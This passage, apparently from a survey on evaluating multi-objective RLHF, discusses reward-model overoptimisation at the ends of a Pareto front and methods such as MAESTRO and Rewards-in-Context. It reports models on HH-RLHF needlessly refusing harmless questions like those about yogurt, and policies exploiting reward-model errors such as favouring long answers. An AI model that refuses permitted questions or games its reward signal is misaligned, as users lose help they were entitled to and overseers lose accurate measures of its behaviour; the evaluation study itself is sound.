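These experiments optimise one reward. With several rewards, the ends of a front are probably most at risk of overoptimisation. For the same KL penalty, a policy with all its weight on harmlessness optimises against the harmlessness reward model twice as strongly as one with equal weights on two objectives. The ends also make a front look wide. One could test whether they are overoptimised by scoring the same policies with a gold model for each objective and plotting these scores alongside the reward models' scores.

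The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who rescored every method's responses with reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO kept the best front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, so its lead does not depend entirely on the original reward models. Rewards-in-Context fell well behind the methods trained with reinforcement learning. It learns to reproduce requested scores from particular reward models, which may make it especially dependent on their errors.

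On HH-RLHF, models needlessly refused some questions, like those about yogurt. Under the new scores, these refusals made the half of each front that put more weight on harmlessness worse on both objectives. Users who asked for more harmlessness would have received less helpful models that were, by the new scores, no more harmless. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful, so refusing is correct. But for the same reason, BeaverTails can't be used to test whether a model also refuses harmless questions.

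A second reward model can share the first one's mistakes, such as scoring long answers too highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends also testing the final system with new human judgements and adversarial prompts. Human evidence on multi-objective methods is scarce. The volunteers who tested PReF and UserAlign judged whether a personalised response suited them. Those judgements don't show whether a whole front is real.

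A direct test would be to have people compare responses from neighbouring models on a front. They should find the responses safer from whichever model has more weight on harmlessness. Eleven models form ten neighbouring pairs, so 100 prompts per pair would require 1,000 judgements for each objective. Two objectives would require 2,000, only slightly more than the 1,800 labels that OGC-DPO uses to train a single model.
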